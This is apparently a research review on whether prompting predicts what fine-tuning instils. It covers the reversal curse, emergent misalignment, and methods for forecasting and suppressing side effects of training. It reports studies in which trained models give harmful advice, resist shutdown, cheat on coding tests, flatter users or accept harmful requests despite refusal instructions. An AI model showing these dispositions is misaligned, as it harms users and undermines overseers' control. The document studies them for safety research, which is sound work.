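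Lin and colleagues attribute the results in both rows to models' tendency to start from names. When told to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an answer, the models usually began with a name from the question or the options. Starting from a name works if training taught the model to go from names to descriptions, but if training taught only the other direction, the model may invent a match. One model attributed an underwater symphony to Xavier Pendleton, although its training data named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer.

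The same training run can therefore look faithful or unfaithful depending on the test format. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with multiple-choice questions could miss a failure that users would see when they ask open-ended questions. Testing only with open-ended questions could likewise miss failures on multiple-choice ones.

Letting the model reason also recovers some of the knowledge. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory in writing, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. When asked to name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model proposed one name after another, recalled what it had learned about each and rejected those that didn't match. This is roughly Bayes' rule. The model draws candidates from *p*(*A*) and checks each one using *p*(*B* | *A*), the direction it was good at.

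The method fails if the model never brings up the right name or misremembers a description. On the celebrity data, it still did clearly worse than putting the facts in the prompt. Without such reasoning, the fine-tuned model didn't improve even with 16 attempts. On syllogisms, by contrast, reasoning brought the fine-tuned model close to its in-context performance. In-context results thus seem to predict a fine-tuned model's performance better when it reasons first than when it answers immediately, at least where it can reach the answer by combining facts in the direction it learned them.

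### Training on the model's own inferences

A more direct remedy uses the prompt to produce better training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draw inferences from the material in its prompt, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning set. They did this in two ways:

- For each sentence, the model wrote rephrasings and reversals. One of the examples in its instructions turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
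- For each document, the model read the full training set and wrote out what followed from combining that document with the others.

On the celebrity data, fine-tuning on the enlarged set raised accuracy on reversals to roughly the in-context level. On the encyclopedia data, it often did better than prompting and even improved answers about rephrased facts. Splitting the enlarged documents into single sentences also helped. A restatement is easy to predict when the original comes just before it, so the model may learn little from seeing the two together.

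An earlier remedy, which doesn't require the model to write out inferences, is to train on each text both forward and backward, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that this greatly improved reversals. However, it only helps when the missing inference is a reversal, whereas a model that writes its own inferences can also add syllogisms and longer deductions.

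The scores improved because the model learned the particular conclusions added to its training data, not because it learned to draw such conclusions from new facts. Once the training set contains "zax are shorter than trillips", a question comparing the two tests a sentence the model has seen. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model on two sets of facts and adding inferences for only one of them. On the other set, the model did no better than one trained without any added inferences.

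Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the model's internals. After ordinary fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B scored near zero on reversals, although the training data showed many other facts in both directions. They then hid parts of each fact and trained the model to restore the full sentence. Accuracy rose to 45.0% for the celebrities and 16.7% for the nonsense comparisons. When they never hid the entity that the reverse question asks for, accuracy fell to 0%.

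The activations for a fact and for its reverse stayed far apart even in the successful models. Given the step from one fact to another, a simple classifier also couldn't tell whether the second was the reverse of the first or an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models store a fact and its reverse separately, though they measured distances on only 20 facts and their classifier could detect only linear patterns. These follow-ups extend the result to other models, but they aren't fully independent replications because Chaudhry also co-wrote Lampinen and colleagues' study.

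In-context ability may therefore show what fine-tuning can teach with better data, rather than what plain fine-tuning teaches. If a model can draw the right inference from examples in its prompt, a developer can have it write that inference down and then train on it. With the "un" pairs, the developer would add "hot" to the prompt. If the model answers "cold", the developer can add that pair to the training set to rule out the unintended rule. If the model answers "unhot", training on its own inferences would strengthen the wrong rule, so the developer would have to write the examples that rule it out by hand.

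Using the prompt this way takes more work than the original prediction, which needs only a few test questions. The remedy has to cover every kind of conclusion that matters, for every fact or situation in the training data, and the developer has to know in advance which conclusions matter.

### Why an earlier comparison found little difference

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* that fine-tuned models generalized about as well as prompted ones, and sometimes better. They used OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters and 16 examples for each method. Fine-tuning made 40 passes over its examples. In two of the three datasets, RTE and MNLI, the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

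The harder test used pairs of sentences that share most of their words. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer thanked the judge" but doesn't imply it. A model that had learned to say yes whenever the words overlap could do well on the ordinary examples but would fail this test. The table shows fine-tuning's average gain over prompting on this test, in percentage points, across ten sets of examples.

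| Parameters | Trained on RTE | Trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 350 million | 1 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

Earlier studies had concluded that prompting generalizes better than fine-tuning, which Mosbach and colleagues attribute mainly to differences in model size. One of those studies compared a fine-tuned model with GPT-3, which has about 500 times as many parameters. Such comparisons can be misleading. In the OPT results, the prompted 30-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model by 11 points on RTE, but neither method had an advantage when both used the smaller model.

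The larger fine-tuned models kept improving on the harder test as the number of training examples rose to 128, while the smallest improved only on ordinary examples. The same increase wasn't possible with prompting, because 32 examples from RTE already exceeded OPT's input window.

Training length can also change the outcome. In some runs, accuracy on the harder test changed abruptly after about 75 steps, so the conclusion depended on when training stopped. Ghosh and colleagues note that some studies whose results favored prompting used only one to five passes over the training data for fine-tuning.

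Mosbach and colleagues' result depends on which checkpoint they evaluate. The table uses the checkpoint with the best accuracy on ordinary examples, and there only the largest models generalized well. When they chose the checkpoint by accuracy on the harder test, smaller models did well too. This second method selects checkpoints using the same test that measures generalization, but a developer could do it with little data. In one experiment, 50 of the harder examples were enough to tell good checkpoints from bad ones.

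The third dataset, in which models judge whether two questions are duplicates, modestly fits the prediction. Most prompted models scored below the baseline of always giving the more common answer, and only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models beat it. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated the MNLI comparison, fine-tuning again generalized better than prompting. On their artificial languages, the two methods generalized equally well. They also found signs that some models' pretraining data had included MNLI, which might explain part of the difference.

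Model size and training length don't fully explain why Lampinen and colleagues found such a large gap in the other direction. Size probably contributes, since small models learn poorly from a prompt, as the 8-billion-parameter Gemini also did on syllogisms. But longer training is unlikely to eliminate the reversal curse, which persisted in every training setting Berglund and colleagues tried.

The two studies also test different abilities. In Mosbach and colleagues' test, the input contains both sentences, and the model only has to apply a rule to them. A model fine-tuned on invented facts has to recall them from its weights, sometimes in the reverse of the order it was trained on, whereas a prompted model can look them up in the prompt. Success in the prompt should therefore be a better sign that fine-tuning will teach the intended behavior when the model applies a rule to the current input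 than when it has to draw conclusions from recalled facts.

A preliminary experiment by Lampinen and colleagues fits this distinction. They taught Gemini an invented procedure resembling calculus, in which "sin" becomes "meep" and *b*ˣ becomes *x*ᵇ. Prompting generally did better with few examples, and fine-tuning improved as the number grew. Performance was about the same on combinations of rules missing from the examples as on familiar ones. The task required applying a procedure rather than recalling facts, and fine-tuning learned it more slowly than prompting but showed no sign of having learned a narrower rule.

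## Behaviors and character traits: forecasting training from prompts and activations

The tasks so far have had right answers, so accuracy could measure what a model had learned. But many behaviors that worry alignment researchers are dispositions, such as flattering users, favoring one politician or giving harmful advice. A developer would want to know before training whether a dataset will instill such a disposition, especially when the examples never show it openly.

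The best-known case is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code, for example by expressing anti-human views. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect in GPT-4o after training on wrong advice about eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong advice on each subject produced more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, such as "give bad advice about cars", and a broad one, such as "harm the user".

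### Why dispositions are harder to score

Researchers usually measure misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions and having another model judge the answers. The misalignment rate is the share of answers judged harmful. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that this rate depends on the judge, the threshold for calling an answer harmful and the choice of questions. A model can also look misaligned when training has only made it less capable. Two models with the same overall rate may behave differently, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behavior. The paper's benchmark therefore scores each of eight behaviors by its change from the original model and measures capability separately.

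The outcome also depends on details of the training data. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained six models on narrowly harmful advice but made half of the training data ordinary chat. Only one model became significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18% (±8 points). *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length explained most of misaligned models' apparent recovery after only a few good examples. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned.

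Such noise in the misalignment rate makes forecasts hard to evaluate, because it would weaken the rate's correlation with even a perfect measurement of the original model.

### Averaging the activations of the training data

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to forecast side effects without training the model at all. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the untrained model on each training example and record the hidden state at the last token, in every layer.
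2. Average these hidden states over the dataset, which gives one vector **h** per layer.
3. Ask the untrained model a test question, such as "What is your favorite animal?", and add α**h** to its hidden state *a* in each layer, so that *a* becomes *a* + α**h**. The number α sets the strength.
4. Sample ten answers to each question and count how often the behavior appears. That rate is the forecast.

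The training data was designed to give a model a preference for pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Human annotators and language models had filtered out examples that seemed related to the preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favorite.

| Preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
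| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |

The forecasts were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted an increase, but it forecast about 13 points and the actual increase was 89. The forecast for pandas was also much too low in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, at 23.2% compared with an actual rate of 63.4% after training.

The New York forecast was in the wrong direction, as the preference for New York fell after training. Training on ordinary data without the bias lowered it even further, to 0.8%, so the bias in the data didn't cause the drop. Fine-tuning can change a model's answers for reasons mostly unrelated to what is distinctive about a dataset, and a developer needs a control dataset to notice this.

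Ranking the four preferences by forecast rate poorly matches their ranking by rate after training (ρ = −0.4). Ranking them by predicted change gives the right order, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the predicted changes differ by only 0.2 points between Reagan and pandas and 0.4 between the UK and New York. Resampling the answers could easily reverse either pair.

Another problem is the choice of α. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer who hasn't trained the model can't know which value is best. For one dataset of ordinary instructions that touch on safety, training raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 41.85%. The forecast was 43.25% with α = 1, 47.25% with α = 2, and 0.5% with α = 3, where the model's output had broken down.

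Subtracting the vector from that dataset also raised the unsafe rate, to 46% with α = −1 and 48% with α = −2. If the vector captured only the data's effect on safety, subtracting it should have lowered the rate. Some of the predicted increase may come from disturbing the model's activations in any direction. The Reagan results are more convincing because adding the vector made Reagan more popular and subtracting it made him less so. With only four examples, the rate rose from 9.4% to 15.6% at α = 1 and fell to 6.8% at α = −1.

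The method also forecast that secure and insecure code would make Qwen3-14B about equally unsafe, at 45.05% and 44.85%. The actual rates were 47.85% and 45.40%, so secure code did slightly more damage. This is surprising given the usual account of emergent misalignment, in which insecure code causes the harm, and it is another reason to include a harmless control. Across all four safety datasets, the forecasts got the direction of change right but ranked the datasets in roughly reverse order (ρ = −0.6).

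Across four comparisons, forecasting took between 10% and 27% as long as fine-tuning. On one A100 GPU, forecasting for the panda data on Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. On Gemma 3 12B, the times were 708 and 7,371 seconds.

This experiment doesn't test in-context learnability. The averaged vector resembles the averaged hidden states that other researchers use as task vectors, but the model reads each training example separately, so it can't learn from several together. Wang and colleagues compared their method with a keyword search, GPT-4o's reading of the data, and random vectors, and none of these alternatives detected the biases. An informative few-shot test would put four of the Reagan examples in a prompt, ask the model for its favorite leader, and check whether the answer changes by more or less than the 6 points from adding the vector.

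### Measuring how much of a trait the data contain

If a developer already has a particular trait in mind, a more targeted vector is available. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language and yields two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without. The persona vector is the difference between their averages:

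**v** = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it).

Adding **v** to a model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. To screen a dataset, one can project its activations **a** onto the vector by computing **a** · **v** / ‖**v**‖. Examples with a high projection resemble the trait in the model's activations, even if a human reader sees nothing unusual. This score concerns one trait, whereas the average over a whole dataset mixes everything the examples have in common. However, the developer has to think of the trait first.

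A related score uses the model's probabilities. Logit-linear selection gives a model a system prompt that states the trait, such as a love of owls, and measures how much more probable this makes each training answer *y* to a question *x*:

score = log₂ *p*(*y* | trait prompt, *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*).

If the system prompt raises an answer's probability from 2% to 8%, the score is 2 bits. In the Bayesian account, this score measures how much evidence the example gives for the trait. Training on the highest-scoring examples should therefore strengthen the trait, even if none of them mentions it.

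Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tried this for eight behaviors in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, selecting examples from an ordinary fine-tuning dataset. Four of the datasets they built raised the intended behavior enough to pass their tests. The researchers were not surprised by the low yield, since the method's inventors designed it for a different kind of training data.

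Both scores are specific to the model being trained, because that model is used to measure the training data. Neither measures in-context learnability, since a persona vector and a trait prompt both come from a description of the trait. An in-context test would show whether the model can pick up the trait from examples.

### When the side effect depends on the data and not the model

It may be possible to forecast the effects of training without using the model. Ye and colleagues used several automated methods to find 6,575 datasets that look fairly ordinary but have surprising side effects. Each has about 150 questions and answers, and training Qwen3-1.7B on it makes one of eight behaviors more common, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In one case, a model trained on everyday questions that showed no sign of distress responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

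Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read samples from 64 of these datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviors each would cause. In 63% of trials, they named a behavior that the data did cause. Random guessing would be right in 50% of trials, because most datasets cause several of the behaviors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets cause. GPT-5.6 Sol named the behavior that the dataset was designed to cause in 57% of trials, compared with 21% for the researchers and 12.5% for random guessing.

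The side effects were also fairly general, as 72% of the datasets had the same effect on five other models from the Llama and Qwen families. If the data largely determine the effect, a test on one particular model adds less. In-context learnability helps with forecasting only to the extent that models respond differently to the same examples.

Models differ most in the side effects that are hardest to guess from the data. The effect transferred to all five other models for 84% of the datasets where it was easy for language models to guess, but for only 53% of those where none of the three auditing models guessed it. Someone reading the data would miss these harder effects, and results from another model would be a poor guide to them. An in-context test may be more useful here. The datasets are small enough that one could put all 150 examples in the prompt, ask the same test questions, and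 compare the change in behavior with the change after fine-tuning. The experiment would need repeated training runs, because some side effects did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

### Why training might favor the broad behavior

A model trained on bad advice about cars could learn to give bad advice only about cars, or to give bad advice in general. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest that models may generalize broadly by default because the broad solution is more stable, an idea they credit to Turner and colleagues. Unlike the broad solution, the narrow one requires the model to check the subject before answering.

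Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the two solutions' loss at a given size of weight change, and how stable each solution is when random noise is added to its weights. These comparisons require training both solutions, so they can help explain emergent misalignment but can't forecast it from the original model alone.

Measurements on fine-tuned models are consistent with the idea. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared activations before and after training in 33 models, using the first five tokens of random web text. Even on this text, the differences revealed the subject of the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments". Removing the difference made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, so part of what they had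 learned was a constant shift in activations, regardless of the input.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this shift. The same effect probably explains why five of the six models in *Activation Oracles* stayed aligned when half of their training data was ordinary chat. A constant shift toward harmful advice makes a model worse at predicting ordinary helpful answers, so training on the mixture penalizes the broad solution. Whether a model learns the narrow or the broad solution therefore depends on what other data it is trained on, and a forecast based on the harmful examples alone would leave out this dependence.

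*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, which researchers can predict from how the original model represents the data. It rejects the popular explanation that training changes the model's persona. However, when the researchers paraphrased prompts or added random tokens to them, neither a general "misalignment direction" in the activations nor a simple distance predicted how the misalignment would change.

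A few-shot test of the same question would put *k* examples of bad car advice in the prompt, ask about unrelated topics, and record the misalignment rate as *k* grows. Fine-tuning on the same *k* examples would give a second curve for comparison. The prediction would hold only if the advice topics and models that produce broad misalignment from a prompt also produced it after fine-tuning, so a single high rate from either method would not be enough to confirm it.

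### Inoculation prompting

An instruction in the training prompt can also change what a model learns from fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning instilled both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it after training, the model answered in English but often still in capitals. They call this technique inoculation prompting.

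They propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to correct. The arithmetic of fine-tuning supports this. For each token, training raises the score of the correct choice in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave it. Suppose the model gives a Spanish first word a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then reduces the push toward Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05, while the push toward capitals can stay the same.

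The same approach reduces emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tests or on odd tastes in art and music ended up much less misaligned when the training prompts included "You are a malicious, evil assistant". They still learned the narrow behavior in each dataset. An instruction that only mentioned writing code didn't help, so the effect depends on the prompt's content.

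Tan and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on what the model has learned about the prompt. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts in the second stage suppressed Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly, though "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. So a name with no natural connection to Spanish could inoculate the model once training had created one.

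*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title, comes closest to a forecast. It measured how strongly each of several prompts brought out an unwanted behavior in the original model, and then how well each prompt, when used during training, kept the model from learning the behavior.

| Unwanted behavior | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
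| Writing code that only passes the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating reviews higher for mentioning ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Writing toxic replies | Qwen2-7B base | 0.69 |

Prompts that elicited the behavior more strongly tended to inoculate better, but the strength of the correlation depends partly on which prompts were compared. Some were neutral or unrelated instructions, which should neither elicit the behavior nor prevent the model from learning it. A group of prompts that score low on both measures can produce a strong correlation even if the two measures are unrelated among the rest. When the behavior was agreeing with users, three prompts elicited it strongly yet inoculated poorly, while every prompt that failed to elicit it also failed to inoculate. Measuring how strongly a prompt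 elicits the behavior therefore seems more useful for ruling out bad prompts than for picking the best one.

These correlations compare prompts for one trait, not several traits within one model, and nearly all the prompts are instructions rather than examples. The results show that what a prompt brings out before training is closely connected to what training puts into the weights, but not that the traits that are easy to elicit are also the quickest to instill.

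One of the prompts was a worked example of code that cheats on its test. This example elicited no cheating from Mixtral but was still an effective inoculation. It was also among the best inoculations for the Qwen2 base model, which no prompt had caused to cheat. The example may have made cheating more probable, but not enough for it to appear in the sampled answers. If so, a developer who only counts instances of a behavior would underestimate what the model had learned from the prompt, and code length would be a more sensitive measure.

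### Traits that no prompt brings out

Inoculation prompting needs a prompt that elicits the trait. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied three cases where no prompt did. They wanted to suppress the trait by other means, but their results are also relevant to claim (c), that tasks hard to learn in the prompt are hard to fine-tune.

In one case, the model couldn't write French, when prompted, in a cipher that shifts each letter according to its position in the word. It also learned the cipher slowly through fine-tuning. The quality of the decoded French was close to 0 after 5,000 examples, about 0.05 after 15,000 and above 0.20 after 50,000. This fits claim (c), but the prompts gave instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would have done with worked examples.

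In another case, a safety-trained model refused to write hate speech when instructed to, but fine-tuning instilled the behavior and inoculation prompting failed to prevent this. The model presumably already had the ability, and its refusal was a poor predictor of what training could produce. In the third case, a base model followed instructions too unreliably for the prompt to elicit flattery.

When a prompt fails to elicit a behavior, the model may lack the ability, refuse to use it, or not follow the instruction. Only a lack of ability is a reason to expect slow training. Examples in the prompt could help distinguish these cases, since a base model is often better at continuing a pattern than at following an instruction.

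Riché and colleagues avoided the problem by first training a LoRA on the unwanted trait alone. They kept this LoRA attached to the model and frozen while a second LoRA learned the task, then discarded the first. This suppressed the unwanted trait well in all three cases, whereas inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. The result supports the proposed mechanism, because supplying the trait through a LoRA instead of a prompt also reduced what the remaining weights learned. Across nine experiments, the method also best balanced keeping the wanted trait with suppressing the unwanted one, but the confidence intervals were wide.

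### Suppressed traits can return

An inoculated model may still have learned the trait and tied it to certain prompts. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, or even negated it, could bring the trait back. Testing only with the ordinary prompt would miss this, just as a multiple-choice test could miss a failure on open questions about invented facts.

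This probably happens because the training data don't specify the intended rule. If every example contains both the request and the trait, the model never sees what it should do without the request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted behavior without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the training set, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training positions. They paired the clean examples with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, and used the inoculation prompt for all other examples.

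In all six experiments, the unwanted trait appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behavior. Mistakenly including examples with the unwanted trait in the clean set made the trait appear much more often, but leaving some clean examples among the inoculated ones had little effect.

Like adding "hot: cold" to a list of "un" words, the clean examples exclude an unintended rule, in this case "show the trait whatever the prompt". An in-context test would need the same contrasts to forecast whether the trait will spread.

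### How the training prompt affects the spread

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no special instruction, and that this persona also influences the characters the model adopts under other prompts. It predicts that a trait will spread widely if it is trained under a prompt close to the default, because that training changes the shared persona, and will stay more closely tied to its training prompt if that prompt evokes a very different character.

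To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning concisely, flattering users and cheating on coding tests. They used 15 system prompts for each behavior, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. Their measure of narrowness is

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts,

leaving out prompts that ask for the behavior. A model that mentions goblins in 70% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the others has a narrowness of 60 points.

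Before training, the researchers ran the original model on 10,000 web passages under each system prompt and averaged its hidden states. The cosine distance between this average and the one for the default prompt correlated with narrowness after training. Within each behavior, the correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama (0.60 and 0.47 as rank correlations). A developer could therefore roughly predict which system prompts will keep a behavior narrow without training on any of them.

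The researchers also changed the distance directly by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, which cut the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then trained this model on the behaviors. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins.

The extra training apparently affected how far the behaviors spread in some way besides changing the distance. In a control, the first stage made the model respond under one unusual prompt as it would under another. This hardly changed the distance, but narrowness for flattery still fell, to 16.9, and narrowness for cheating rose to 26.0.

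The default persona's role also suggested a way to contain a behavior. The researchers added a penalty during reinforcement learning for departing from a reference persona. Cheating on coding tests fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

This measurement, too, is made before training and doesn't test in-context learnability. It compares system prompts for a given behavior, so it can't rank behaviors by how easily a model learns them, and it forecasts how far a behavior will spread rather than how quickly it will appear. It does show that any forecast should account for the system prompt. A developer who tests examples under one system prompt and trains under another could correctly predict that the model will learn a behavior but be wrong about where it will show up.

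Another experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* shows that prompting and fine-tuning can affect the same disposition very differently. A system prompt telling Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 76.1%, while fine-tuning raised it to 100% without any system prompt. When told to refuse harmful requests, the fine-tuned model still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none under the same instruction.
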